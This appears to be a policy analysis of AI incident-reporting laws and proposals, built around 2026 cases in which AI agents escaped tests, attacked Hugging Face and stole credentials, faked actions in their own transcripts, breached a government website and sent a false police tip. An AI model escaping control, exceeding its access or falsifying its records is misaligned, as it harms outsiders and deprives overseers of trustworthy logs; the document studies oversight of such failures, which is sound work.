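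The guidance covers some failures that cause no harm, but it does not cover ordinary wrong answers, even dangerous ones. For example, a medical summary that omits a drug would not qualify, because the agent did its assigned task badly but crossed no boundary.

Its ten practices range from preparation to public reporting. Companies should give agents only the access they need, limit communication between them, and expect them to find and exploit weaknesses. Companies should also create a way for outsiders to report incidents. Hugging Face might have reached OpenAI sooner if it had known whom to contact.

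Hoefer reports that the guidance asks companies to preserve the evidence they have, reconstruct what the agents did, and keep logs that are hard to tamper with. It then asks them to look for the root cause and write a report before strengthening controls and resuming work. Tamper-resistant logs matter because OpenAI's agents had faked some of the actions in their own transcripts. Analysts who rely on a transcript that an agent can alter may reconstruct events that never happened.

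The guidance recommends that companies validate and secure their monitors as well as switch them on. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the guidance also warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress earlier that month that frontier companies did almost exactly that, because they have so much data to go through. The guidance also recommends outside auditors and more executive involvement in decisions to pause or restart work. OpenAI's on-call staff had made such a decision in June without senior leaders understanding what the agents were doing.

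NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test of the laws

California's law did not require a report when AI agents broke out of a test, attacked another company and stole credentials. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office added that the law is not meant to require every cybersecurity incident at an AI company to be reported.

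Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. Three of California's four categories require actual harm to people or property on a scale that the attack did not reach, which leaves only the fourth, deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and that the test had not been designed to elicit an attack on a real company. They found it hardest to show that the attack demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

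When Snow spoke, nobody had told the public whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's evidence of faked actions came out 16 days later, on 26 August. It strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law has the order wrong, because a report is meant to let officials start an investigation, but they may need an investigation to tell whether an incident is reportable.

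Even if the law had applied, it would have added little. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so it would have had until 4 August to send the state a short statement. It published a fuller account on 21 July.

Legislators were also unsure what the absence of reports meant. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with companies' names removed. If it lists few incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether few occurred, companies missed them, or companies judged them too minor to report.

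OpenAI notified the EU of the attack. Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to, because the attack arguably caused none of the harms listed in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. The AI Office considered OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with competitors.

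Deadlines would have made more difference in two other cases. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached an Australian government website for health statistics before emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

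They would have helped much less with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Claude sent it on 18 July, Anthropic detected it in late September, according to Hoefer, and the police heard on 7 October. At least 65 of those 81 days passed before anyone at Anthropic knew, so the police would still have waited more than two months if the White House's demand for immediate disclosure had applied and Anthropic had obeyed it.

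### Lawsuits, investigations and bills

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack, and on 16 November the state sued OpenAI. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state accuses the company of endangering the public and argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these claims. The case shows that a company can be sued over an incident it had no duty to report.

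Fischer and Presta note that federal computer crime law is hard to apply when an AI agent acted on its own, because prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission.

Fischer and Presta write that the European Commission's AI Office had opened an investigation by late November. But Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission was still planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month. The earlier steps were apparently requests for information. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than California's under SB 53. However, some lawyers argue that the Commission can't apply them to internal tests because the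 AI Act exempts research.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 with better protection against models that get around a company's internal security, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in which they promised several layers of controls and audits.

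Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That bill would have required yearly outside audits of safety practices, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Auditors might have noticed that OpenAI ran its tests without enough isolation, but they might have missed the message board, which became important only after the agents began using it.

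According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Congress was considering three main proposals by early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions.

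The evaluators could be most useful for finding hidden failures, because they might examine a company's records before anyone reported a problem. But most of that draft's measures would take 18 months to begin, and none of the three proposals was law.

### Driverless cars and school buses

Regulators can do more when a failure is easy to see and an independent source keeps recording it. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driverless taxi moving around a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation the next month.

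Waymo had to report certain crashes, but that requirement didn't cover cars that illegally passed a school bus without hitting anyone. The best evidence of these violations came from Austin, Texas, where cameras on school buses record vehicles that pass illegally. By 20 November, the school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the school year began in August, including one while a child was still in the road.

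In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles. It had already updated their software, so no car had to go back to a garage. A company can fix every copy of a driving program within days, much as OpenAI could withdraw its chatbot model.

The repair did not fully work. The cameras kept recording illegal passes after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. It made a preliminary finding that one January case had another cause. The car had asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active, and the worker had wrongly answered no. Changing the driving software alone would not prevent that mistake.

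This case shows the value of checking a repair against evidence the company does not control. Waymo could announce a fix, but the school district could soon see that its cars were still passing buses. The test was simple because a camera can show both the stop arm and the car, but most AI failures cannot be observed so directly.

Knowing about the failure did not lead to a quick solution. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at the start and end of the school day until it fixed the problem, but Waymo declined. The recall process let regulators follow up, but it did not guarantee that the first repair would work.

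### GovAI's recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI, a research organisation, proposed seven changes to reporting rules. Most would help people learn more from incidents they already know about. Some could also bring hidden ones to light:

| Recommendation | Possible effect on failures that nobody has noticed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Investigating a near miss may expose related failures |
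| Cover training, testing and internal use | Little by itself, but it includes the settings where the 2026 break-ins began |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Investigators may ask for records that nobody has examined |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | A victim can alert the right developer |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Staff can search old records when they learn what to look for |
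| Test legal protection for early, candid reports | Companies have less reason to fear what they might find |
| Follow up on repairs and share lessons | Other companies learn what to search for |

The last recommendation has the best evidence. OpenAI's account of its attack prompted Anthropic to run the search that found its own first three incidents, which nobody had reported.

Requiring companies to keep data would support such searches. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months, it would probably never have found its January incident. Transcripts can contain private information about users, so storing them longer increases the privacy risk, though less so for tests that involve no users.

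Better attribution would have saved a week in the Hugging Face case. If agents carried reliable identification, PyPI and the Philadelphia police might also have warned Anthropic about what their automatic filters caught. Agents that people run privately, or that have reason to conceal their origin, would be harder to identify.

Independent investigations can also uncover problems beyond the incident that prompted them. For example, Anthropic came across its January incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

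None of the seven recommendations would require a company to search its records routinely. Even if all of them had been law in spring 2026, Anthropic would have had to report its April break-in only after finding it, and it might still not have looked before July.

### The case against wider reporting duties

Wider reporting exposes companies to legal risk. A useful report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when. Hoefer points out that this information would be just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but it does not bar the state from using them against the company. A company that saw California sue OpenAI may ask its lawyers to make its next report as vague as possible.

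American aviation regulators give pilots limited immunity when they report honest mistakes. GovAI's proposal to test legal protection follows similar reasoning. Protection for all AI incidents would be hard to justify, because people whose systems an agent had damaged might lose a way to prove their case. Protection for near misses alone would disadvantage victims much less.

Low reporting thresholds could also overwhelm a regulator. CyberScoop reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from tests over the summer. If companies reported 2,000 cases in three months and an official spent two hours on each, the work would take 4,000 hours, or about eight full-time officials. If companies also reported ten near misses for every incident, the regulator would need about 80 more. Officials might also start dismissing reports, as reviewers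 do when a monitor raises too many false alarms.

To reduce the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a brief notice first and the details later, or group less urgent events in periodic reports. Regulators could also stop collecting reports on a type of event once they understood it well. This approach seems better than California's current threshold, under which most reportable incidents would be disasters that the government would hear about anyway. But periodic summaries can leave out details that would have revealed a new kind of failure, so regulators would need access to the underlying records.

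A duty to report AI failures may discourage companies from looking for them, which is the objection most relevant to hidden failures. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a risk assessment can trigger a report, but no rule sets how thorough the assessment must be, companies have a reason to do it badly or skip it. Matias and Zhang similarly argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports easier to file.

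A simple calculation shows when this incentive is strong. Suppose reporting an incident that a company found itself costs the company C in legal fees and bad publicity. If it does not look, there is a chance q that an outsider will find the incident, and the cost will then be m times as high. Ignoring the cost of the search itself, looking is cheaper only if

q × m > 1.

If outsiders would find one incident in ten, a developer has an incentive to report voluntarily only if being caught would harm it more than ten times as much as reporting. The first two victims that Anthropic contacted had not noticed its agents, so the chance that outsiders find this kind of failure may be quite low. Legal protection for self-reported incidents would reduce the harm from reporting relative to being caught, and an outside audit would raise the chance of being caught.

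This calculation leaves out other reasons to search. Companies want their products to work, and their staff may care about the people their systems could hurt. Anthropic searched its test runs in July although no law required it to. But a rule also has to work for less conscientious companies. Requiring them to search a fixed minimum share of their transcripts would remove their advantage in not knowing about failures. An inspector could check that a company had done the search even if it had found nothing.
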